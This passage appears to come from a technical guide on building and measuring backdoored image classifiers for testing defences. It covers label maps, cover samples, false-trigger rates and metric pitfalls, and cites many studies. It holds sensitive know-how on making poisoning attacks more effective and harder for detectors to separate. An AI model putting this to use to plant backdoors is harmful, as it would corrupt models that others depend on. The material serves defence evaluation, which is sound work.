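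Wang and colleagues also tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images during the early epochs (passes through the training set). With a single target, the loss on poisoned images fell quickly, as one would expect from a rule as simple as "trigger means $t$". This advantage over clean images shrank as they added targets, and with ten targets the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. A network that has to recognise the class before it can apply the label map can hardly learn the map first.

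With more classes, each class gets a smaller share of the poisoned images. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 500 poisoned images, or 2.5 for each of the 200 classes. At this rate, Wang and colleagues could not get the backdoor to work at all, even with only 20 target classes. Using fewer targets doesn't reduce the number of source classes the network has to recognise.

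The same poisoning rate can therefore produce attacks of different strength. A rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 gives each pair 250 poisoned images. To match that on CIFAR-100, a tester would have to poison half the training set. Papers nearly always give the rate, but for an all-to-all model the number of poisoned images per pair is a better guide to how well the network could have learned the map.

### The choice of label map matters too

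Even with the same number of poisoned images, the attack success rate depends considerably on which classes share a target. Wang and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 200 random two-target maps, all at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and scored each map by how well it grouped similar classes together. The correlation between that score and the attack success rate was 0.514, so the grouping accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success rate. Most of the random maps scored poorly.

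Wang and colleagues got a higher success rate from the same amount of poison by choosing a map in which similar classes share a target that looks unlike them. With five targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, they report a success rate of 73.0% for such a map, compared with 50.7% for random maps.

The ceiling argument predicts this. A network that confuses cats with dogs can still give both the intended target label if the map assigns them the same one, and a boundary around a group of similar classes is simpler to learn. The benefit should disappear as the groups shrink to single classes, which happens at 100 targets on CIFAR-100, and it mostly did. The average gain was 25.8 points with 10 targets, 17.5 with 50 and 5.7 with 100. When Wang and colleagues switched off the grouping and kept the rest of their method, attack success fell by 23.8 points with 20 targets and by less than one point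 with 100.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the method, picking targets that look unlike their sources. Across all-to-all maps on CIFAR-10, the distance between source and target had a correlation of 0.416 with success. Wang and colleagues take this as support, though they say it is not statistically significant. The idea is plausible, since turning a cat into a dog means moving the image between two classes that the network already finds hard to separate. But where classes can be grouped, distance explains less than the grouping does.

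They also found that, with five targets, triggers that replace a small patch of pixels had a higher success rate than patterns blended over the whole image. They attribute this to the blended patterns interfering with the features that identify the class. That would hardly matter in an all-to-one attack, because the network doesn't need to identify what is under the pattern.

A test with one random label map is a sample of one. Two papers may use the same trigger, rate and number of targets and still get backdoors of different strength, only because one paper's map happened to group cats with dogs.

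### When training fails

The results so far come from settings in which the attack at least partly worked. Several groups have had more trouble.

Zhao and colleagues could not get Bpp to converge at a poisoning rate of 10% with its published code, so they used 20%. The team that built the detector for class pairs with a shared trigger tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. They poisoned 200 images per source class, about a fifth of the number of clean images in each class. With an 8 by 8 pixel patch as the trigger, the average success rate fell from 99.5% for all-to-one models to 90.2% for models with three random class pairs and 81.0% for models with five. Most attempts failed with eight pairs and with all ten classes mapped to other classes, and the team left those models out of its tests.

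The patch was large enough for the network to detect, since the all-to-one models responded to it almost perfectly. The all-to-all map was also learnable, because a faint pattern over the whole image reached 82.3% with all ten classes moving, on models with a clean accuracy of about 88%. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where patches did better than whole-image patterns. The best trigger for an all-to-all backdoor apparently depends on the dataset and the training set-up, and nobody has a general rule for choosing it.

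The most extreme case comes from spiking neural networks, whose units pass on discrete pulses instead of continuous values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, used recordings of hand gestures from a camera that registers changes in brightness. A fixed trigger had a success rate of 100% in the all-to-one setting, but only 63.86% (standard deviation 15.46 points over ten models) when the model had to label each gesture as the next one. Doubling the poisoning rate lowered the all-to-all success rate to 11.81%. A trigger that adapted to each recording fell from 100% in the all-to-one setting to 0% in the all-to-all setting.

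The accuracy ceiling cannot explain these numbers. In the all-to-one experiments, the models with the fixed trigger classified about 98% of clean recordings correctly. A network that had learned the map should have come close to that, so something went wrong in training. Li and colleagues call the effect of the extra poison counterintuitive and do not explain it. They adapted an all-to-one attack because they knew of no all-to-all attack designed for spiking networks, so a more suitable method might do much better.

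Other experiments had less difficulty. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained all-to-all models on GTSRB with seven attacks. They poisoned 10% of the training set, an average of about 91 images per class, although the classes vary in size.

| Attack on GTSRB | Clean accuracy | All-to-all success | All-to-one success |
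|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 97.84% | 91.88% | 93.35% |
| Blended pattern | 98.54% | 95.72% | 99.98% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.16% | 96.56% | 99.86% |
| Input-aware | 97.25% | 85.78% | 96.39% |
| WaNet | 98.88% | 98.82% | 92.94% |
| LIRA | 96.64% | 96.59% | 100% |
| SSBA (hidden, different for each image) | 97.88% | 95.43% | 99.53% |

All of these backdoors work, and none has a success rate above its model's clean accuracy. In the WaNet row, the all-to-all version unexpectedly beat the all-to-one version by almost six points. This may be ordinary variation between models. When Liu and colleagues trained WaNet and input-aware all-to-one models for ten different target labels, the success rates ranged from 89% to 99%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence about the label map.

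GTSRB also suits all-to-all backdoors because networks recognise its 43 classes almost perfectly, so the ceiling on attack success is close to 100%. Liu and colleagues' all-to-one models cover five datasets, but they list all-to-all models only for GTSRB. MNIST is easier still, and the all-to-all digit model that Gu and colleagues trained in 2017 was almost as reliable on triggered digits as on clean ones. The same recipe can fail on larger photographs, so success on digits doesn't show that an all-to-all backdoor generally takes no more effort than an all-to-one backdoor.

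The number of classes seems to matter less than how well the network can tell them apart and how many poisoned examples of each it sees. A tester can check both before using a model to judge a defence. For a permutation, the success rate for each source class should be close to the model's accuracy on that class, as it was for the nines in the 2017 digit model. An average can hide a class whose pair the network never learned. If success is far below accuracy, the network has learned only part of the map, and a defence may seem to work only because the backdoor was already failing. More poisoned images per pair will often close the gap, but the spiking networks are a reason to measure again after retraining.

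## Making test models with a source-specific backdoor: cover samples

A source-specific backdoor tends to affect classes other than the intended source class. Suppose a tester wants triggered stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs while every other triggered sign keeps its label. If the tester just stamps the trigger on some stop signs, relabels them as speed-limit signs and trains as usual, the network misclassifies triggered stop signs as intended, but it usually misclassifies many other triggered signs too.

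### How a trigger spreads beyond its source class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured the spread on GTSRB. They stamped a small box on 200 images from one class, about 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them as class 0. On average over five runs, 99.6% of triggered images from the source class got the target label. So did 54.6% of triggered images from all 43 classes taken together. (The second figure includes the source class, but one class in 43 can add only a few points.)

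Tang and colleagues also stamped the box on random images that belonged to none of the classes, and 98.7% of them got the target label. The trigger must therefore have been nearly enough to produce that label without an image from the source class.

It is less clear why almost half of the ordinary images kept their labels. One possible reason is that the trigger adds a fixed amount to the target's logit, and training only requires this amount to exceed the correct class's lead over the target on source-class images. Many images from other classes would have a larger lead and keep their labels. An image with no recognizable subject has hardly any lead, so the trigger would nearly always move it to the target class. This explanation is a guess, but it fits all three figures.

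The spread grows much faster with the number of source classes than with the number of poisoned images. The table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that got the target label.

| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

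When all the poisoned images come from one class, the network can rely partly on that class's features as well as the trigger, whereas poisoned images from ten classes have little in common except the trigger.

Other groups have seen the same effect. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, call it "collateral damage". For each of two faint triggers, they trained 25 CIFAR-10 models to label triggered automobiles as trucks. Many of the models also labelled a large share of triggered images from other classes as trucks. They attribute this to those classes' resemblance to the source class. *L-RED* (2020) suggests instead that the network learns the trigger independently of the source class. The results with random images favour the second explanation, at least for the box trigger, though resemblance may help explain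 why some classes are affected more than others. The spread can be nearly as strong as the attack itself. After attacks on a single class pair, Xiang and colleagues found success rates above 80% for several other pairs with the same target.

Networks confuse similar classes, so some images get the target label even without a trigger. *L-RED* therefore defines a class as affected only if the network gives the target label to significantly more of that class's images with the trigger than without it.

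Some triggers rarely work on images from outside the source class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained one-to-one CIFAR-10 models with seven kinds of trigger. With a small patch, 54.3% of triggered images from other classes got the target label, compared with 3.6% for WaNet and 2.5% for Bpp. WaNet and Bpp still succeeded on more than 90% of source-class images. A tester who uses either of them may not need to do anything more to keep the backdoor source-specific.

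### Filling the missing case

The ordinary recipe leaves one case out of the training data:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Source class | True label (clean images) | Target label (poisoned images) |
| Other classes | True label (clean images) | No examples |

A network can fit these examples equally well by assigning the target label to every image with the trigger or only to source-class images with the trigger. Networks often learn something close to the first rule, which is simpler.

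An attacker can rule it out by filling the empty cell with cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues call this the targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. The training loss then has a third sum, added to the usual two for clean and poisoned images:

$$\sum_{\text{cover}} L\big(F(\delta(x)),y\big)$$

The network learns from clean images of the source class that the class alone is not enough for the target label, from cover samples that the trigger alone is not enough, and from poisoned images that the two together are. The trigger's effect must therefore depend on the class, much as it must for an all-to-all backdoor.

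Cover samples should not come from the target class. A triggered image of class $t$ with the label $t$ fits both the source-specific rule and the simpler rule that every triggered image gets the label $t$, so it does not help keep the model from learning the simpler rule. Yang and colleagues take cover samples only from classes that are neither source nor target.

Tang and colleagues varied the number of cover samples to find out how many the attack needs. They kept the poisoned images at 2% of the GTSRB training set, about 800 images from one class.

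| Cover samples, share of training set | Number, about | Success on the source class | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% | 160 | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% | 240 | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 320 | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.0% | 400 | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The false-trigger rate is the share of triggered images from outside the source class that get the target label. Without cover samples it would have been around 60%, judging by the earlier experiment with 600 and 1,000 poisoned images. About 40 correctly labelled cover samples, one for every 20 poisoned images, removed most of these false triggers. The attack's success rate on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% at all ten doses tested, with no clear trend.

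Extra cover samples made no difference beyond about 0.6%, which may be partly because few errors remained that they could correct. Tang and colleagues describe the last column as the share of triggered images from other classes that the model misclassifies. If that includes all mistakes, not only those that produce the target label, some of the remaining 4.7% is ordinary error, since these models also misclassify about 3.5% of clean images.

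The cover samples do not have to come from every class. In the GTSRB models that Tang and colleagues built for testing defences, the 400 cover samples came from only two classes. A tester who copies this set-up should measure the false-trigger rate separately for the classes that supplied no cover samples.

Cover samples also complicate the poisoning rate. They should count towards it because the attacker has altered them, but a reported rate of 2% may include only the mislabelled images. Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting separate rates for mislabelled and correctly labelled triggered images. They call an attack that uses both kinds of image a "mixed label attack".

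### What changes inside the network

Tang and colleagues projected the representations of all training images labelled as the target class, both clean and poisoned, onto two dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most.

Without cover samples, the clean and poisoned images formed separate groups. In a model with two source classes, poisoned images from both classes overlapped but were separate from clean images of the target class. The trigger affected the representation far more than the image's original content did. With cover samples, the clean and poisoned images mixed. This makes sense because a strong signal that depended only on the trigger would also push the cover samples into the wrong class.

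However, points that overlap in a two-dimensional projection can still be separate in the full space, which has hundreds of dimensions. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation, which varies the training images slightly at random. The poisoned images remained visibly apart from the clean ones. The silhouette score, which here runs from 0 for groups that overlap completely to 1 for groups that are cleanly separate, was 0.47 for an ordinary patch attack and 0.29 for TaCT. Cover samples had weakened the separation, but a stronger clustering method still picked out all the poisoned images.

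### How hard it is to get both rates right

Tang and colleagues concluded that TaCT could be as easy to carry out as earlier attacks, because it needs a similar number of altered images. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *CASSOCK* that source-specific attacks can hardly achieve both a high success rate and a low false-trigger rate. In their face recogniser, the basic recipe reduced the false-trigger rate to zero, but only 48.7% of attacks succeeded.

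Yang and colleagues trained ten models for each setting, with and without cover samples, and used as many cover samples as poisoned images. In each pair of figures below, the first is without cover samples and the second is with them.

| Dataset and label map | Trigger | Poisoned images, about | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | Patch | 50 | 92.2%, 92.1% | 54.3%, 24.6% |
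| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | Faint chessboard | 100 | 90.5%, 94.0% | 58.4%, 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | Blended patch | 1,000 | 90.5%, 91.7% | 41.8%, 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | Single pixel | 1,500 | 93.0%, 92.0% | 36.4%, 4.3% |
| GTSRB, seven-to-one | Patch | 1,250 | 100%, 99.1% | 98.8%, 6.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (40 classes), seven-to-one | Patch | 360 | 98.6%, 85.2% | 90.4%, 34.1% |

On CIFAR-10, cover samples hardly affected attack success and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. With 50 or 100 cover samples, about a quarter of triggered images from other classes still got the target label. With 1,000 or more, this false-trigger rate was 4% to 7%. The triggers also differ from row to row, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the number of cover samples matters as well as their ratio to the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rate at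 which each attack still worked well, but a tester who doesn't need to hide the attack can use more samples.

On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, cover samples lowered attack success by 13 points, and a third of triggered images from other classes still got the wrong label. This may be partly because these models classify only about 65% of clean images correctly. Recognition mistakes limit attack success, as with an all-to-all backdoor, and here they also cause false triggers, because the network may mistake an image from another class for one from a source class.

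A rough calculation suggests that classification mistakes explain only part of the false-trigger rate. Suppose the network always gave the target label to triggered images that it recognised as one of the seven source classes, left its other predictions unchanged, and spread its mistakes evenly over the 39 wrong classes. The success rate would then be about 71% and the false-trigger rate about 7%, both lower than the measured 85.2% and 34.1%. Real mistakes are not spread evenly, but almost all of them would have to fall on the source and target classes to produce a false-trigger rate of 34%. The networks were probably still relying on the trigger alone for many images. There were about 360 cover samples for 32 classes, so each class had only about 11 to correct this.

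Newer work on other kinds of data has had the same problem. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) used recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and triggers that alter only the timing, for example by delaying the recording. Attack success was close to 100% when the trigger was meant to work on every class. When they tried to limit the backdoor to certain classes, using the same three groups of training examples as TaCT, success fell to about 80%, and 27% to 41% of triggered recordings from other classes also got the target label. They say that the training needs further modification.

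Both views can therefore be right. The attack needs few altered images, as Tang and colleagues said, and it works well on traffic signs because networks recognise them almost perfectly. It becomes harder when the network often confuses the classes or when each class has few cover samples. Adding cover samples has a drawback, since Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more cover samples lower both rates and more poisoned images raise both. A tester has to adjust the two numbers together and check both rates after each change.

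The terminology can also mislead anyone searching the literature. Miah and colleagues call their class-restricted setting "sample-specific", a term that usually describes a trigger that differs from image to image. *CASSOCK* uses SSBA for a source-specific attack, while other papers use it for an attack with a different hidden trigger in each image.

### Other uses of correctly labelled triggered images

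Attackers also add triggered images with correct labels for reasons that have nothing to do with restricting the backdoor to certain classes.

Cover samples can make the trigger more exact. An ordinary backdoor responds to many variations of its trigger, so a defender who searches for the trigger by optimisation only has to get close. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, measured how much the trigger in an image could change before the backdoor stopped working. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected backdoors more easily when they tolerated larger changes. Zhu and colleagues therefore add images with a noisy copy of the trigger and the correct label to the usual poisoned images with the exact trigger. This teaches the network to ignore inexact copies. The search becomes harder because the optimiser follows the slope of the model's output, which now changes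 only very close to the exact trigger. Large steps skip over that region, while small steps are slow and may end elsewhere.

The other use of cover samples is to blur the separation between poisoned and clean representations. Qi and colleagues stamp the trigger on images from all classes, relabel a random subset as the target class, and leave the other labels correct. TaCT instead decides whether to relabel a triggered image by its class. No simple rule fits the randomly relabeled data, so the network has to use each image's content as well as the trigger.

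Adding cover samples weakens the backdoor. With 150 mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set, a pattern blended over the whole image had a success rate of 89.0% with no cover samples, 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450. Qi and colleagues limit this loss by training on weakened, incomplete copies of the trigger and using the full trigger in the attack. Without this, success was only 52.1% even with 150 cover samples. Their two attacks had silhouette scores of 0.11 and 0.09, well below TaCT's 0.29.

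The resulting backdoor is still all-to-one, because the attacker wants the full trigger to work on every class. A model built this way therefore cannot replace a source-specific test model, even though its training set also contains correctly labelled triggered images from many classes.

Some detectors can find a backdoor even when the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap. Yang and colleagues tested a method that examines only the finished model and a few clean images, and it detected the attack by Qi and colleagues in 98% of trials. Some newer defences still need the two groups to be separate. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a model that is biased towards the backdoor and uses the two clusters in its representations to tell poisoned images from clean ones. Attackers can also mix the two groups without correctly labelled triggered images. In self-supervised learning,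 where a network learns from unlabelled images, *DSBA* (2026) optimises its triggers until poisoned and clean images form a single cluster.

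## Measuring attack success and false triggering

A tester who has a backdoored model and its trigger needs to know how often the trigger changes the model's labels for images from the source classes, and how often it changes labels it should leave alone. Both are proportions, but papers calculate them over different sets of images, and using the wrong set can make a backdoor that works almost every time look like one that failed.

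### One matrix for every rate

The tester first measures clean accuracy, overall and for each class, because an average can hide a drop in the target class, as it did in the 2017 road-sign models.

Next, the tester stamps the trigger on every test image, including images of classes that the attacker supposedly left alone, and records the resulting labels in a matrix. If class $i$ has $n_i$ test images, then

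$$M_{ij}=\frac{\#\{x\text{ of class }i:\;F(\delta(x))=j\}}{n_i}$$

is the share of triggered images of class $i$ that the model $F$ labels $j$. Each row adds up to 100%. Here is an invented example, with five classes of equal size and a backdoor meant to turn class 3 into class 1 and change nothing else.

| True class | Labelled 0 | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 | Labelled 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
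| 0 | 91% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 77% |

The success rate for a class pair s to t is a single cell, $M_{st}$, which is 96% here. For a label map $S$ with several source classes, collected in a set $Q$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{s\in Q} n_s\,M_{s,S(s)}}{\sum_{s\in Q} n_s}$$

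In an all-to-one attack, $Q$ contains every class except the target. Images from the target class must be excluded from the count because the model gives them that label with or without a backdoor.

The false-trigger rate for a target $t$ uses column $t$ of the matrix, but only the rows of classes that are neither a source nor the target:

$$\text{FTR}_t=\frac{\sum_{i\notin Q,\;i\neq t} n_i\,M_{it}}{\sum_{i\notin Q,\;i\neq t} n_i}$$

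In the example, classes 0, 2 and 4 have false-trigger rates of 6%, 4% and 20%. The average is 10%, which is only half the rate for class 4. A map with several targets needs this calculation once for each target. An all-to-all backdoor has no false-trigger rate, since no class lies outside $Q$.

Some of these errors have nothing to do with the trigger. A tester can find out how many by filling in the same matrix for an honestly trained model, using the same triggered images.

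Clean accuracy and attack success do not indicate the false-trigger rate. Yang and colleagues trained GTSRB models without cover samples, with seven source classes sharing a target. A one-pixel trigger gave 97.0% attack success and 95.3% clean accuracy, and a faint chessboard pattern gave 96.8% and 94.9%. However, the false-trigger rate was 85.8% for the one-pixel trigger and 16.3% for the chessboard pattern.

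Images that belong to no class have no row in the matrix, so they need a separate test. The tester can stamp the trigger on random images and count how many get the target label. Because the network must label every image, some may get the target label even without the trigger, so the tester also has to run the same images without it and compare. For an all-to-all backdoor, the natural check is whether $F(\delta(x))$, the label with the trigger, equals $S(F(x))$, the label that the map $S$ assigns to the class the model predicts without the trigger.

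Testing on random pictures can be harsher than measuring the false-trigger rate. Tang and colleagues found that random pictures got the target label far more often than ordinary images when all the poisoned images came from one class. They don't report this figure for models trained with cover samples, so it is unclear whether a false-trigger rate of about 5% on real signs would be as low on random pictures.

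### How the wrong denominator hides a backdoor

The invented matrix gives a success rate of 96% if the tester divides by the images of the source class, 32% if the tester divides by the images of all four non-target classes, and 45% over all five classes. All three describe the same model. With more classes the gap widens. Take 43 classes of equal size, one source class with 97% success, and a false-trigger rate of 4.7%, close to what Tang and colleagues measured with cover samples. Averaged over the 42 non-target classes, the share of triggered images that get the target label is

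$$\frac{97\%+41\times 4.7\%}{42}\approx 6.9\%$$

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that searches for triggers using only a model's outputs, says that most attacks require a success rate above 95%. By that standard, a pooled rate of 6.9% would suggest there is no backdoor, even though the trigger works on 97% of source-class images. If the source class is smaller than average, as it may be in GTSRB, the pooled rate is even lower.

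Scoring an all-to-all backdoor against one fixed label is worse, because a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one. Suppose a ten-class model follows the cyclic map perfectly, and a tester adds the trigger to every image in a balanced test set and counts how often the model predicts class 4. The model assigns only images of class 3 to class 4, so the score is 10%. A clean model also scores about 10%, because it correctly labels the images of class 4. Excluding those images separates the two models a little, with 11% for the backdoored model and close to zero for the clean one. Repeating this for all ten labels gives the backdoored model 11% each time, so a tester looking for a score of 95% could easily miss the backdoor.

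Not everyone leaves out images that already belong to the target class. Popovic and colleagues keep them in so that the denominator stays the same for every class, and argue that the difference is small, especially when success is close to 100%. That is right for a working backdoor. But if ten equal classes share a target and the true success rate is $s$, the rate with target images included is about

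$$0.9\,s+0.1$$

because nearly all the target's own images keep their label. At $s=100\%$ the two agree. At $s=0$, which is what a perfect defence would achieve, the second still reads 10%. A reader comparing two defences from two papers could mistake this for a remnant of the backdoor.

Attack success can also be overstated. Popovic and colleagues score each triggered image against a label function, which is the right idea for any map, but for a source-specific map a tester has to count only images from the source classes. Otherwise, with one source class in GTSRB, correctly labeled images from the other 42 classes also count as successes, and a model with no backdoor and 96.5% accuracy would match the attacker's map on about 94% of triggered images.

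Averaging over easy cases can make a result look better than it is. For example, the attack in *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) divides the source class into four groups and gives each group its own trigger, so a trigger can misfire on the wrong group as well as on the wrong class. Four triggers can appear in 15 combinations, which gives 60 ways to pair a combination with a group, and only four of them should work. Over the other 56, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.0%. But 44 of those put several triggers on one image, which the model was trained to ignore, and they succeeded 0.02% of the time. In the remaining 12, where the image carried a single trigger meant for another group, the average was 14% and the highest value 27%.

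### How many test images, and how many models

A rate measured on a few images is uncertain, and breaking results down by class pair makes each group small. The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images in 43 classes, or about 294 per class on average, and some classes have far fewer. Suppose 58 of 60 triggered images get the attacker's label. The measured rate is $\hat p=96.7\%$, and a 95% interval for the true rate, by Wilson's formula, is

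$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96,\; n=60$$

which comes to roughly 89% to 99%. (The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run past 100%.) So 60 images cannot tell a backdoor that works nine times in ten from one that almost never fails. With 1,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the same measured rate would give an interval of about 95% to 98%.

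Small samples are an even bigger problem for false triggers, where the ideal count is zero. If none of 60 triggered images from some class gets the target label, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

These intervals cover only the choice of test images. Retraining with a different random seed can change the success rate much more. Wang and colleagues ran every setting five times in their study of attacks with several target classes. After fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons and then retrains briefly, a backdoor with eight targets had an average success rate of 47.1% with a standard deviation of 40.4 points. Without the defence, the rate was 87.4%. Success rates can't fall below 0% and are unlikely to rise above 87% after the defence, so a standard deviation of 40 points is close to the largest possible. The defence must have nearly removed the backdoor from some of the five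 models and had little effect on others. Since none of the models may have been near 47%, the five separate results would have been more informative than their mean.

### Reporting both rates

*CASSOCK* illustrates why attack success and false triggering should be reported together. One version of its attack makes the trigger look different in poisoned and cover samples, another builds the trigger from features of the target class, and a third does both. Wang, Gao and colleagues compared these versions with the ordinary recipe of poisoned and cover samples, using one source class and averaging over six runs. Each cell below gives attack success, then the false-trigger rate.

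| Dataset | Ordinary recipe | Different look | Target features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2%, 5.6% | 99.1%, 0.7% | 96.4%, 3.8% | 97.3%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8%, 13.7% | 95.3%, 1.5% | 93.5%, 2.7% | 96.3%, 1.7% |
| GTSRB | 93.4%, 15.1% | 95.9%, 2.3% | 94.6%, 3.5% | 96.2%, 1.9% |

The two better versions stay above 95% attack success and below 2.5% false triggering on all three datasets. They raise attack success by only two or three points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the larger improvement is in false triggering. On GTSRB, the ordinary recipe misfires on about one in seven triggered signs from non-source classes, and the better versions on about one in fifty. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, since every version stayed within 1.3 points of a clean model.

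The definition of false triggering in *CASSOCK* counts triggered images from "non-source classes", which taken literally includes the target class, but the results suggest that target-class images were mostly or entirely left out. On CIFAR-10 the target is one of nine non-source classes, and its images are nearly always still classified as the target, so including them would have pushed the false-triggering rate to at least about 10%, well above the measured 1.5%.

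Wang, Gao and colleagues measured success on 2,000 triggered source-class images, but CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class. Unless the 2,000 are a total over several runs, some must be repeats or training images, and a network usually does better on images it has trained on. This could not explain the wide gap in false triggering, but it makes the two-point differences in success less reliable.

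In the face-recognition experiment, the ordinary recipe reached 48.7% success and the version with a different look reached 86.1%, both with no false triggers. Comparing success at the same false-trigger rate is fairer than comparing results at different rates, because changing the amounts of poisoned and cover samples moves success and false triggering together. However, the 86.1% was probably measured on a small number of different test photographs, since the source class was one person and the dataset has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people.

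Both rates also apply only to the exact trigger that the tester stamps on the images. *CASSOCK* describes another kind of accident, in which an innocent user of a face recogniser, who may belong to any class, happens to wear glasses that resemble the attacker's. Measuring the false-trigger rate with the exact pattern gives little information about such cases, so a tester who cares about them also has to try altered copies of the trigger.

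### One quantity under many names

Almost every group that measures false triggering has its own name for it.

| Source | Name used | Triggered images counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Global misclassification rate | All classes |
| Tang and colleagues | Misclassification rate (outside the source class) | Every class except the source |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | False positive rate (FPR) | Non-source classes |
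| Yang and colleagues | Collateral damage | Classes that are neither source nor target |
| Cheng and colleagues | ASR-other-label | Other classes, with the trigger that matches the image's group |
| Miah and colleagues | False Trigger Rate | Other classes |

The global rate also counts successful attacks on the source class, which make up a larger share of it when false triggers are rare. In the example with 97% success and 4.7% false triggering, the successful attacks account for about a third of the 6.9% global rate.

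"FPR" is the name most likely to mislead. In most of the security literature, it is the share of clean models or clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags, so a low FPR means that the defence rarely raises a false alarm. In *CASSOCK*, a low FPR means that the attack is precise. Tang and colleagues use "false positives" in the usual sense when they test a screening method, and Yang and colleagues use the term only for clean models that a detector flags.

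Not all recent papers report both attack success and false triggering. Yang and colleagues (2025) and Miah and colleagues (2026) do for their source-specific models, as do Cheng and colleagues, whose success rates were 92% to 94% on the source class and 11% to 20% on other classes. *BadPatches* (2025), which studies image models that split their work among several sub-networks, explains source-specific attacks but lists only clean accuracy and attack success as measures. Abad and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, without fixing which classes those inputs come from. This is harmless for an all-to-one backdoor, but for a source-specific one, either the 97% or the 6.9% in the earlier example could be reported as the attack success rate.

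These are only a handful of papers, but the pattern makes sense. Groups that train with cover samples do so to reduce false triggering, so they measure it, while groups that study all-to-one attacks have no false triggering to measure. The gap is in work that covers both kinds of backdoor with one set of measures.

### After a defence

After an attempt to remove a backdoor, a lower attack success rate doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. The model can give a triggered image from a source class the attacker's label $S(y)$, the true label $y$, or some other label. The shares of images in these three groups add up to 100%, and a user of the model wants the share with the true label to be large.

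Suppose an all-to-all model had a success rate of 87%, and two defences each reduce it to 6%. After the first defence, the model labels 85% of triggered images correctly. After the second, it labels 30% correctly and scatters the rest over wrong classes, perhaps because retraining disturbed the label map but the trigger still changes the label. An attacker who wants a particular label now rarely succeeds against either model, but one who only wants a stop sign to be misclassified still succeeds most of the time against the second.

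Many comparisons of defences do not show whether triggered images get their true labels back. In the study by Wang and colleagues, fine-pruning cut the success rate of a ten-target backdoor from 86.7% to 5.8%, while the other five defences left it above 70%, but the study reports only attack success rates after each defence. *CASSOCK*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, reports the share of triggered images repaired by a defence that cuts out suspicious regions and fills them in. This is closer to what a user needs, although the paper does not specify whether a repaired image must get its true label or only lose the attacker's.

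The baseline for accuracy on triggered inputs is an honestly trained network's accuracy on the same inputs, which was 82% for the 2017 road signs with the yellow square. A repaired model that scored 82% on those signs would have recovered completely, though comparing that score with clean accuracy would make the repair look incomplete.

For a source-specific backdoor, the tester also has to recompute the false-trigger rate after the defence. Retraining on a few clean images can weaken what the network learned from both poisoned and cover samples, but not necessarily at the same rate. If success on the source class falls from 95% to 60% while false triggering rises from 2% to 20%, the backdoor is weaker but affects other classes more often, which the success rate alone would not show.

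## Choosing ready-made test models: benchmarks and competitions

Several projects publish classifiers that already contain backdoors, or code that produces them. These can save a tester much of the training work, but the tester still has to find out each model's label map, which is often all-to-one. The main exception is TrojAI, a US government programme that released many models with source-specific backdoors. All-to-all backdoors with a single trigger are harder to find ready-made, so a tester who needs them will probably have to train them.

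### Benchmarks built from published attacks

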